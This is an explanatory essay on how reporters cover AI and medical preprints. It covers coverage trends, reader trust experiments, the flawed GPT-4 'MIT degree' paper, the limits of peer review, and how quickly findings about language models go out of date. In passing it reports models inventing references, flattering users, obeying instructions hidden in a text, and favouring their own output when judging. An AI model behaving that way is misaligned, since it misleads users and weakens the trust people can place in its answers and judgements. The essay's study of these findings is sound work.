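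Researchers posted more than 30,000 preprints about COVID-19 in the first year of the pandemic, and reporters could not wait months for reviewed versions. Much of the coverage was useful, but some went badly wrong. *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024) describes a bioRxiv paper from 31 January 2020 that claimed similarities between the new virus and HIV and suggested that the new virus might have been engineered. The paper was gone from the server within two days, but the claim had already spread through news sites, podcasts and social media.

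Alperin and his co-authors studied whether reporters kept using preprints after the pandemic. They used Altmetric's records for 92 English-language outlets that had each mentioned journal research at least 100 times in every year from 2014 to 2023. The records included 61,115 mentions of preprints from nine servers and 2.3 million mentions of journal articles. The researchers then projected the pre-pandemic trend through the end of 2023 and compared it with the outlets' actual coverage.

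A year into the pandemic, preprints made up 4.5% of the outlets' mentions of research, compared with the 2.4% expected from the earlier trend. By the end of 2023, the share was 2.1%, below the 3.5% expected from the trend. There were about 470 mentions in December 2023, 68% below the forecast of about 1,470.

The 68% shortfall in preprint mentions exaggerates how far reporters turned away from preprints in particular, because mentions of journal articles were also 35% below their forecast. Relative to journal articles, preprints lost about half of their expected mentions. The forecast also assumes that the growth of the 2010s would have continued for another four years. Alperin and colleagues think the pandemic made reporters more careful, which fits what reporters had told them in interviews, but counts of mentions cannot show why coverage fell.

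arXiv was the exception. Its estimated mentions at the end of 2023 matched the forecast, although the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be anywhere from about half the forecast to about one and a half times it. The study has no separate figure for AI, and arXiv also hosts physics, mathematics and other subjects. Since most AI preprints go there, the retreat from preprints in biology and the social sciences probably did not extend to AI. The boom that followed ChatGPT may even have propped up arXiv's numbers while reporters lost interest in its other subjects. The data cannot settle that, and they stop three years ago.

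### How often reporters mention it

The fullest account of how reporters handle preprints is Alice Fleerackers's doctoral thesis, *Unreviewed Science in the News* (2023). The thesis combined interviews with an analysis of published stories and found that what reporters said they did differed from what appeared in print.

Of 457 stories from 15 outlets about 100 COVID-19 preprints from the first four months of 2020, about two in five did not mention that the paper was a preprint, preliminary, unreviewed or unverified, according to Times Higher Education's *Journalists ‘gloss over’ preprints’ unreliability*. More than 90% linked to a preprint, according to a University of Washington summary (2021), but a fifth of the stories did not make clear that the link led to original research. Most stories that warned readers gave a single warning, typically that the work had not been peer reviewed.

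*How are preprints communicated online* found that *Wired* and the medical site Medscape almost always described the preprints as uncertain, while the *New York Times* and The Conversation did so less than half the time. Academics write most of The Conversation's articles, so writers who know about peer review evidently don't always mention it. *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic* (van Schalkwyk and Dudek, 2022) examined 80 stories from four South African outlets and also concluded that reporters needed to improve, despite published guidelines.

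*Science in motion* (Fleerackers, Moorhead and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 19 health and science journalists from seven outlets in the second half of 2021. The journalists liked preprints because they were new, free to read and relevant to their readers. Some valued the edge over competitors who waited for journals, and one found authors easier to reach while the work was fresh. They worried most about misinforming people, and even those with advanced degrees in science doubted their ability to tell a good preprint from a bad one.

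Most of these journalists thought it important to say that a preprint was unreviewed. Their answers may differ from the published stories partly because the interviewees were specialists, whereas in early 2020, in the words of one account of the research, "basically every journalist had to be a science journalist". General reporters have similarly begun covering AI since ChatGPT appeared, but nobody seems to have counted how often stories about AI preprints mention that they are unreviewed.

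### What readers make of the word "preprint"

Telling readers a paper is a preprint helps only if they know what that means. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) asked 1,702 Americans to define the word after they had read a news story about one. A definition counted as accurate if it mentioned that the paper was unreviewed, already public or not yet in a journal. About 28% of the college students in the sample and 10% of the other adults gave an accurate definition. Others thought a preprint was a news article awaiting publication, or a version written to be easier to understand. Half the participants had read a story that explained the term, and the explanation helped the students but not the other adults.

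*Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) tested whether the word "preprint" changes how far people believe a finding. In most of the experiments, participants read short descriptions of five findings from psychology and economics, such as that people dislike doing nothing. The researchers told one group that the findings came from preprints and another that they came from peer-reviewed journals. Participants rated each finding's credibility from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

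| Participants | What the preprint group learned | Preprint | Peer-reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 in Germany | Only that the findings were preprints | 4.09 | 4.24 |
| 466 in the US | Only that the findings were preprints | 4.58 | 4.73 |
| 113 students in Germany | What peer review is and that preprints lack it | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| 727 in the US | That preprints are not peer reviewed | 4.42 | 4.65 |
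| Same experiment | The same, with a short explanation from the authors | 4.39 | 4.65 |
| Same experiment | The same, with a short explanation from nobody in particular | 4.31 | 4.65 |

The word "preprint" alone made no significant difference to readers' trust. People trusted the work a little less when they learned that it had not been peer reviewed, and the short explanations did not reliably add to that effect. In another experiment, 52 Germans read the long explanation and then rated preprints and journal articles in general, side by side. The gap was much larger, with preprints rated 4.00 and journal articles 5.63, but newspaper readers seldom see the two together.

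Even the effects of a third of a point may overstate the effect on ordinary readers, who may be skimming on a phone and never reach the sentence about peer review. In the two American experiments, Wingen and colleagues excluded people who twice failed a simple question about what they had just read, which removed more than a quarter of the participants in each.

In April 2021, Ratcliff and colleagues gave 415 American adults a real news article instead of a short description. The *Scientific American* story covered a preprint suggesting that COVID-19 vaccines still protected people who had no side effects. Some versions called the paper a preprint and briefly explained the term, and others called it "a study". The researchers also varied how much the story hedged, using words such as "may" and admissions of what the scientists did not know.

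The preprint label did not affect any measured outcome, including trust in the scientists or the article. But readers of the hedged versions found the science less certain, trusted the scientists and the article less, and were less willing to be vaccinated, although the doubts in the story were about side effects, not whether the vaccine worked. These effects were small and appeared mainly in people who said they did not like reading about uncertain science.

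The team suspected that the label had been too easy to miss, so in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) tested a fuller one in a *Washington Post* story about booster vaccines. It added that outside experts had not evaluated the study and no journal had published it. They showed the story to 431 adults and 837 students. Both groups noticed the label, and neither trusted the scientists or the article less because of it. The label made the science seem less certain to the students but not to the other adults. The words "may" and "could" did make it seem less certain to the other adults, this time without reducing their trust in anyone.

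The two sets of experiments disagree less than they seem to. Wingen and colleagues asked people to judge the finding, while Ratcliff's and Wicke's teams mostly asked about the people reporting it. A reader can trust a reporter more for admitting that a result is shaky. The experiments all used research on psychology, economics or COVID-19, so the results may not carry over to AI. Their practical advice is still to write "Other researchers have not yet checked this study", which is clearer than "preprint", and to use verbs as cautious as the evidence. Ratcliff told the University of Georgia's *What is a preprint* that "just telling the public that it's a preprint is not enough".

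### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting comes from *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, a paper that appeared on arXiv on 15 June 2023. Its authors had collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of the courses that MIT students need for degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). They reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could answer every question in a test set drawn from the collection, once they had removed questions with images and chosen the right prompts. People on social media were soon saying that GPT-4 could earn an MIT degree.

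Three MIT undergraduates, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, examined the paper's published data and code. Within about two days they posted a rebuttal, *No, GPT4 can't ace MIT*, which described three main problems.

About 4% of the test questions had no answer because they referred to missing information or were not really questions, so a perfect score should have been impossible. The authors had also put worked examples in the prompts to show the model what a good answer looked like, and some were almost identical to the question the model was about to receive, with the answer included.

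The third problem was that GPT-4 marked its own answers against the official solutions, and the program kept trying other kinds of prompt until GPT-4 marked an answer right. On a multiple-choice question, this would eventually produce the correct option even if the model had no information about the subject.

The authors later withdrew the paper, though they said on arXiv that they did so because they lacked permission to release the data. Anyone who reported the perfect score in the first two days was repeating an error.

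The case is a strong argument for waiting a few days, but a weaker one for waiting for peer review. The students found the problems in two days, while a conference would have taken months. They did it by reading the questions and going through the code, which reviewers don't have to do. If the authors had posted the paper without its data, the perfect score might have stood for much longer.

Early coverage can harm researchers as well as readers. Wingen and colleagues recall that Germany's largest newspaper ran a front-page attack on a preprint about the coronavirus in children, criticising preliminary analyses without saying they were preliminary. Researchers often post preprints to get comments and fix mistakes. They are likely to post less, or later, if they expect their mistakes to make headlines.

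### The case against waiting

By the time a paper about an AI model has passed review, the model may be several versions out of date. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured the delay for 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that tested or compared language models. For each one, Gabashvili found the release date of the newest model tested and counted the days until the paper appeared:

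model age at publication = date the paper appeared − date the model was released

In 2024, the median was 504 days for journal articles and 226 days for preprints. In 2026, it was 569 days for journal articles and 228 days for preprints. For most of the publications, the model had a successor with a known release date, and in 2026, 97% of these publications came out after the successor.

Peer review explains only part of the 278-day difference in 2024. Gabashvili had the dates on which journals received the manuscripts of 545 articles. The newest model studied was a median of 299 days old on that date, and the article appeared a median of 137 days later. A reporter who waits for the journal version therefore loses about four and a half months to the journal's process. The rest of the delay comes from choosing a model, running the tests, writing the paper and perhaps being turned down elsewhere.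 Among articles that came out after a successor to the model they studied, four in five were already behind when the journal received them.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The 2024 figures come from 445 journal articles but only 42 preprints, and the preprints were not earlier versions of those articles. Most of the sample concerns health, where studies can need ethical approval and human judges. Preprints tested models about 109 days newer than those in manuscripts arriving at journals, after Gabashvili adjusted for the year and for how each paper was found. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis also allowed for the subject, the particular model and the method of testing. The figure for the delay at journals is more reliable because it depends only on dates in the articles' own histories.

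A story about a preprint is more likely than one about a peer-reviewed paper to describe a model that readers can still use. A result about an older model can still be right, though, and later models may share the same faults.

Some papers are also never reviewed. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that almost a quarter of computer science preprints on arXiv never appear in a reviewed venue, and many company reports on new models are never sent to a journal or conference. A reporter who covered only reviewed papers would miss some of the most important documents in the field, while people on X discussed them without any outside comment.

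Even when preprints are reviewed, they often change little. Ratcliff and colleagues cite comparisons of COVID-19 preprints with their journal versions in which substantial changes to the evidence were uncommon. infoDOCKET's *Preprints Often Make News. Many People Don’t Know What They Are* excerpts a news report in which Fleerackers says that some preprints are "arguably better than many journal articles".

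In 2026 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research, proposed to require preprints. If the requirement takes effect, health reporters will face the same choice as AI reporters, because many more medical papers will be public before a journal has accepted them.

### What conference review checks

Peer reviewers at AI conferences normally read a paper in whatever time they have between their own projects, then write comments and a score. They judge whether the idea is new, whether the authors compared it with the right alternatives, and whether the results support the claims. They often ask for another experiment or a more modest conclusion. They don't normally repeat the experiments themselves, though readers may imagine they do. Peer review is still worth having because it removes some mistakes.

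Reviewers don't usually run the code, inspect the raw data or confirm that the experiment took place, so they can miss invented data like those in the MIT student's paper on AI and materials. They also judge only the paper, so nobody at a conference approves the press release or the thread on X.

Peer review is also under strain. Zhou and colleagues describe conferences that accept papers largely for novelty and reject most submissions, many of which are resubmitted the next season, overloading reviewers. They cite a study of one leading conference in which less confident reviewers tended to give higher scores to papers by well-known authors.

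The organisers of NeurIPS tested their peer review in 2021 by sending 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed much more often about weak papers than about good ones. Rejection is therefore weak evidence about whether a paper is correct, and acceptance is useful but modest evidence.

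Journals also publish findings that don't hold up. All five findings that Wingen and colleagues used came from *Nature* or *Science*, which are among the most selective journals. Two of the five had already failed to replicate in a large project in 2018.

A reporter should also check which part of a conference accepted a paper. Most big AI conferences host workshops, which are small meetings with lighter review. An author can truthfully say that a workshop paper was "accepted at" the conference.

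### Rules at outlets and servers

Newsrooms have different rules for covering preprints. Some of the journalists in *Science in motion* said their employers required them to disclose that a preprint was unreviewed. A staff writer at the science site IFLScience said the site considered whether readers needed a story at once or could wait six to eight weeks for review, and chose to wait in the vast majority of cases. A staff writer at MedPage Today, which serves doctors, said preprints had come to be covered like any reviewed article.

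The preprint server bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, warn the press not to report their preprints "as conclusive". During the pandemic, arXiv used a notice on its COVID-19 papers to ask news media not to present them as established without consulting several experts. arXiv has no equivalent notice on ordinary AI papers, though the advice would suit them equally well.

*Using an expert survey and user feedback to construct PRECHECK* presents a free checklist to help people without scientific training judge a preprint. The developers built it because they could find almost nothing of the kind for the public.

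### Checking an AI preprint

Most of the journalists Fleerackers and her colleagues interviewed said they checked preprints by asking scientists who had no part in the work. One described sending the study to some experts and taking "a day or two" to gather its strengths and weaknesses. Which experts a journalist asks matters as much as how many. The acknowledgements show who has already helped the authors, and an AI researcher at a rival company may have a reason to judge the paper harshly. For a paper about AI and essay writing, someone who studies how people learn to write will probably notice more than someone who builds chatbots.

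The GPT-4 case shows how much a reporter can learn from the data without special training. If the authors have posted their questions, a reporter can read 20 of them in less than an hour and notice that a question is missing its diagram or that the prompt contains the answer. If the data are not available, the reporter can ask why and include the reply in the story. A company may have good reasons to keep test questions private, such as preventing the next model from being trained on them, but readers should know that outsiders cannot check the result.

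The reporter should find out which model the researchers tested, and when. Many papers are vague about this. Gabashvili had to set aside 246 records that did not give a version. In one collection of 761 studies from a medical review, 210 named only "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. The most useful question for the researchers is whether they have tried the newest version. If they haven't, "a model released in 2024" is more accurate in a headline than "AI". Trying a few of the study's questions on a current chatbot can suggest what to ask next, but a handful of attempts cannot show that the problem has gone away.

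The last check is the sample size, and AI papers often have more than one. "Your Brain on ChatGPT" had 54 participants but based its main conclusion on nine of them. A test of a model has a number of questions and a number of attempts at each. If a model gets 40 out of 50 questions right, it scores 80%, but the usual margin of error gives a range of about 69% to 91%. With 400 out of 500, the range is about 76% to 84%. If a preprint reports that one model beat another by three points on 50 questions, the difference is one or two questions.

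## What readers come to believe about AI research

Even if every reporter made all of these checks and every headline matched its paper, readers could still get a false picture of AI research. They would see only the papers reporters chose, and reporters prefer surprising findings and large effects. Two calculations with invented numbers show how much that choice alone can mislead readers.

### Why surprising findings are less reliable

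Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their tests detect a true hypothesis 80% of the time and give a positive result for a false one 5% of the time, the usual limit for statistical significance. The 100 true hypotheses then produce 80 positive results, and the 900 false ones produce 45. If newspapers accurately report all 125 positive results, only 64% of the stories describe something true.

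If the hypotheses were less surprising and half of them were true, the same tests would give 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones, so 94% of the stories would be right. The researchers and reporters are equally careful in both cases. In general:

share of positive results that are right = (power × *p*) ÷ (power × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of hypotheses that are true and *f* is the share of false hypotheses that pass the test. The table uses the same power and false positive rate throughout, with counts rounded.

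| Hypotheses that are true | Correct positive results | False positive results | Share of stories that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

The result assumes that surprising hypotheses are less often true, which is usually reasonable because they conflict with what earlier evidence suggested. But a general reporter may be surprised by something specialists accepted long ago, and such a finding is much more likely to be true. The calculation also does not apply to a mathematical proof checked by computer, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because such a check does not pass one in every 20 false proofs.

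If reporters waited for a second team to get the same result, about 97% of their stories would be right. About 64 of the 100 true hypotheses would pass both tests, but only two or three of the 900 false ones would. This assumes that the two teams do not make the same mistake. AI researchers often use the same public test questions, and a flawed set could mislead both teams.

The 5% figure may also be too optimistic. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* gathers reviews from 17 fields that had used machine learning. The reviews found errors affecting 294 papers. Every field had cases of data leakage, in which a program gets information during training that it should not have until the test, and so looks better than it is. If 20% of false hypotheses passed the test instead of 5%, only 31% of the positive results about surprising hypotheses would be right.

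### Why striking numbers shrink

Reporters also prefer large effects, and this causes a different distortion. Suppose that each paper reports an effect equal to the true effect plus a random error. True effects and errors both follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, so zero stands for the typical paper in the field. Reporters cover the papers with the largest 3.3% of reported effects. (In Yang and colleagues' data, 3.3% of journal articles made the news.)

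The covered papers report an average effect of 3.16 units, but their true effects average 1.58. A paper gets into the top 3.3% because its true effect is large, its error pushed the result up, or, most often, both. True effects and errors vary equally in this example, so on average each contributes half of the reported effect. If other researchers repeated these studies, the new errors would average zero and the average result would fall by half. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

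The reporters in this example chose reasonably well. The papers they covered have true effects averaging 1.58 units, compared with zero for the average paper and 2.23 for the best selection they could have made if they had known the true effects. Readers would be right that these papers describe unusually strong effects, but would think the effects are twice as strong as they are.

Better measurement reduces the problem. For example, a test with 500 questions has smaller errors than one with 50. If the errors varied only half as much as the true effects, the true effects of the covered papers would average 80% of the reported ones. The distortion would also shrink if reporters chose papers for their relevance and paid less attention to effect size.

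Similar shrinkage has occurred in psychology. Fabry and Fischer (2015) recount in *Replication* that a group of 270 scientists repeated 100 experiments from three leading psychology journals. Significant results had appeared in 97% of the original studies but appeared in only 36% of the repeats, and the effects were half as large. The exact match with the calculation is a coincidence, and journals rather than newspapers had chosen these studies. But journals also like positive and striking results, so a reporter who picks a journal's most striking papers is choosing from papers that editors have already selected.

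### What became of medical studies in the news

In medicine, many teams often study the same question, so researchers can check whether later work confirmed the studies that newspapers covered. In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False*, Gonon, Konsman and colleagues (2012) took the ten studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that newspapers covered most in the 1990s and followed the research on each until 2011.

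Seven of the ten papers were the first to study their question. Later research refuted or greatly weakened the findings of six, and Gonon and colleagues thought the seventh was unlikely to be right. In 1996, for example, researchers reported that 49% of children with ADHD had a particular version of a gene, compared with 21% of healthy children. When others pooled the later studies, the figures were 23% and 17%. The gene seems to matter, but far less than readers of the 1996 stories would have thought.

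One of the ten studies found no effect. It reported in 1994 that diets high in sugar or the sweetener aspartame did not change children's behaviour, and 24 newspaper articles covered it. The wider research supports the finding. A negative result can evidently make the news when it contradicts what many parents believe.

*Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to 4,723 studies that linked a risk factor, gene or other biological marker to one of 12 conditions, including depression and breast cancer. Each study was part of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies of the same question. Newspapers covered 156 of the 4,723 studies within a month of publication.

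The researchers treated the meta-analysis as the best estimate of the truth. They counted a study as confirmed if it agreed with the meta-analysis on whether there was a significant effect and in which direction, and if its effect was no more than twice as large as the meta-analysis found. Even with that generous allowance, only 76 of the 156 studies (49%) were confirmed.

Among the studies that newspapers covered, meta-analyses confirmed 34% of those that were the first on their question and 56% of the later ones. Yet newspapers covered 13% of all first studies and 2.4% of later ones. All 53 of the first studies they covered had found an effect, and they covered none of the 174 that had found no effect.

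Studies in prestigious journals were much more likely to get news coverage. But among the first studies of genes, brain scans and other factors people cannot choose, the covered studies from prestigious journals were not significantly more likely to be right than other covered studies. Yang and colleagues found that papers in the news also tend to have more citations, but citations do not guarantee that a paper will hold up.

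Dumas-Mallet and colleagues did not run the same check on the thousands of studies that newspapers ignored, so their figures cannot show how much of the problem comes from reporters' choices and how much from the research itself. Their results fit both calculations but concern links between risk factors and diseases, which are hard to establish. Nobody seems to have run this check on AI papers in the news.

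### Findings about AI that no longer hold

A finding about an AI model can be right when researchers publish it and still mislead people a year later, because the developer has replaced the model. This differs from a medical finding that later studies refute, which was wrong, or too strong, from the beginning.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how often this happens. The two Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each test on 20 newer models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates. They then compared the trend on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

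relative effect = effect in today's models ÷ effect in the original paper

If newer models show the effect just as strongly as the original ones did, the result is 1, and if they no longer show it at all, the result is 0. Queen and Zou called a finding expired if the value was 0.2 or less. In one of the papers, from 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. By this rule, that finding expires once the trend falls to about 11% fake references. Two recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented references when Queen and Zou gave them the same prompts.

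| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters, inventing references, missing facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Some social biases, inventing names of software packages, obeying instructions hidden in a text |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Preferring their own output when judging, praising what the user likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

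Results also varied by topic. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, as had six of the 11 about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Three of the 10 findings about models that judge or review other work had persisted or become stronger. One expired finding was that models preferred abstracts written by AI, and that trend has since reversed.

TechInsider's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian report on the study, says that the original papers appeared between late 2022 and late 2025, and that the expired findings lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic six weeks after researchers described the habit, but they kept stereotyping Black women as resilient for more than three years.

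The 44% may not apply to all AI research, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, which may have been unusually striking to begin with. If so, some would have shrunk on any second test, as in the calculation about large effects, even if the models had not improved. Queen and Zou checked whether they could reproduce the original results, which should help to separate this shrinkage from the effect of better models.

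Companies may also have trained newer models on the published test questions. A model that correctly counts the letters in "strawberry", a famous example, may have learned the answer rather than how to count. Testing the same abilities with new questions would show how much this matters.

An expired finding can still be true of some models, because the verdict depends on the trend across all 20. A person using an old or small model may still encounter the fault, and even a much smaller fault can be serious. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, considers any rate of invented references above zero too high.

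The study also covers only the behaviour of models, so it cannot show whether findings about people, such as the effect of chatbots on students' persistence or memory, go out of date. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, suggests that findings about trust, learning and work often last longer than models' test scores, although they still depend partly on which model people used. He has not tested this idea.

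Old results can also be useful when they show several obsolete models failing in the same way. Reiter (2026), in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting*, argues that such a failure may reveal a basic limit of the technology. Some of the weakened findings fit this idea, including the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B does not recognise that B is A. A reporter therefore cannot dismiss a finding merely because the model is old.

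Even accounts of the study overstate its findings. The subtitle of Turner's post says that most claims about language models "don't hold up a few months after publication", but only 44% of the findings had expired, and those had lasted more than a year on average. TechInsider's headline says that models flatter people more and more. One such finding did become stronger, but more than half of the findings about sycophancy and deception had expired.

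### Why old headlines remain

Iacono attributes the problem partly to grammar. A report that GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024 will always be true, but "large language models achieve 68%" may become false as soon as better models appear. Headlines favour the second form because it is shorter and sounds more important.

Many papers make the broader statement themselves. Turner cites a paper published in *PLOS One* in April 2026, which reported that doctoral students "consistently outperform" generative AI on two kinds of exam question. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner praises the study and notes that the researchers acknowledge this limitation in the discussion section, but most readers of a news story would never read that section.

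Press offices also present findings about older models as findings about current AI. In a September 2026 headline, University of Arizona News announced that "generative AI succumbs" to misinformed pressure and argument in conversation. The seven models in the study included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, all of which have much newer successors. Queen and Zou found that the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects has largely disappeared. The two tests differ, and newer models may still give way in a long argument, but a study of these seven models cannot support a headline about current AI.

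The delay before publication, which Gabashvili measured, makes this common. In Iacono's collection of 40 papers and reports from the year to July 2026, 35 had tested at least one model family that already had a public successor. Only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono picked the 40 to cover a wide range of subjects, so the proportions may not be typical. The problem may get worse, since scientists are moving between models faster. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) found that researchers' use of a model peaked 27% sooner with each later year of release.

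Publicity may even help make a finding out of date. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems" and that new research can have "a very short shelf life". A company can learn from a story about invented references what its customers will complain about. If the company then fixes the problem, the story has been useful, but people can still find the outdated story through a search engine years later.

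Nothing prompts a newspaper to update a story about a fault in an AI model when a newer model passes the same test. The original article was accurate, so the editor has nothing to correct and the researchers have no reason to withdraw the paper. Newspapers also rarely report findings that a problem is absent, at least in medicine. Companies do announce improvements, but readers have little reason to connect a higher test score with an alarming headline from two years earlier.

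### How far corrections travel

Even when a paper is formally corrected, the correction seldom reaches people who saw the original story. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues counted 234 newspaper articles about the 35 first studies that meta-analyses later failed to confirm. Only four articles told readers that a finding had been refuted.

A 2003 study in *Science* reported that a genetic factor made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Fifty newspaper articles covered it, and nine more covered two studies that agreed with it. Newspapers covered none of the eleven studies that failed to find the same link. In 2009 a meta-analysis in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, contradicted the original finding, and four articles covered it. Newspapers continued to cite the 2003 study long afterwards.

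In another case, three newspapers covered a study that corrected an earlier finding, but none mentioned the contradiction, even though two of them had covered the earlier study. The earlier study, in 1999, found that people with ADHD had 70% more of a protein that transports dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The later study, in 2009, found 19% less of it in one part of the brain.

A journal can also retract a paper, which means formally withdrawing it because of errors or misconduct. Hao Peng, Daniel Romero and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát published a study in 2022 of the online attention that retracted papers receive, and *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) summarises related research. Retracted papers often get more attention than other papers, both on social media and in the news, and people have often stopped discussing the results by the time the retraction comes.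 The retraction can also bring a paper new readers. A small group of people on Twitter criticise the papers.

The averages hide large differences between papers. *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022) reports an average of 7.09 original tweets per retracted article and 5.64 per article for the others. Tweet counts varied so much within each group that a few very popular papers could account for most of the gap. According to *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025), more than half of the retracted articles from 2012 to 2021 had no recorded mention in the news or on social media.

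Readers are more likely to notice a mistake in a paper that many people read, as happened with the invented study of AI and materials scientists. The extra attention bad papers get therefore does not prove that the public finds them more attractive. Reporters covered that correction in detail, but few corrections involve such a scandal.

These studies count articles and tweets, so they show the furthest a correction could have spread. Someone who reads a correction may still remember the original claim better.

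### What people believe about AI research

Surveys provide very little evidence about which AI findings people believe. IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports on a Harvard survey that did test 5,403 American adults' knowledge of AI. Among the men, 53% said they recognised AI executives the researchers had invented. Men were more likely than women to make such claims, but the gap in factual knowledge was much smaller.

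The survey did not ask about research, but it suggests a problem for surveys that do. If many people claim to know an executive who does not exist, many would probably also claim to have heard of a study that does not exist. Asking people "Have you heard that ChatGPT harms memory?" would therefore be a poor way to measure how far the story had spread.

In experiments, exaggerated headlines misled people who read nothing else, and a note that a finding had not been peer reviewed slightly lowered trust in it. But these experiments were not about AI research and tested people soon after they read the material, so they cannot show what a person believes after seeing dozens of AI stories over two years.

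Many people probably still think chatbots usually invent their references, because the claim was true in 2023, received a lot of attention and was never formally corrected. Readers probably also overestimate how well the average striking finding will hold up, since newspapers rarely tell them when one fails. Both claims are inferences, because nobody has measured either belief and traced it to news coverage.

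Other sources could matter as much as the news. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may have noticed that it now counts letters correctly, despite old headlines about its mistakes. A bad experience with an early version may also have led someone to distrust all later ones. Readers who follow AI closely probably correct some of their beliefs, while people who see one headline and never return to the subject have no reason to.

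Researchers could test the effect of old headlines with a fairly inexpensive survey. They could randomly assign people to see either a headline such as "AI invents most of its references" or one that reports the same finding with the model and year, and then ask both groups how often a current chatbot invents references. Asking again a month later would show whether any difference lasted. To get the correct answer, the researchers would have to repeat the original study's test on current models in the same month as the survey.
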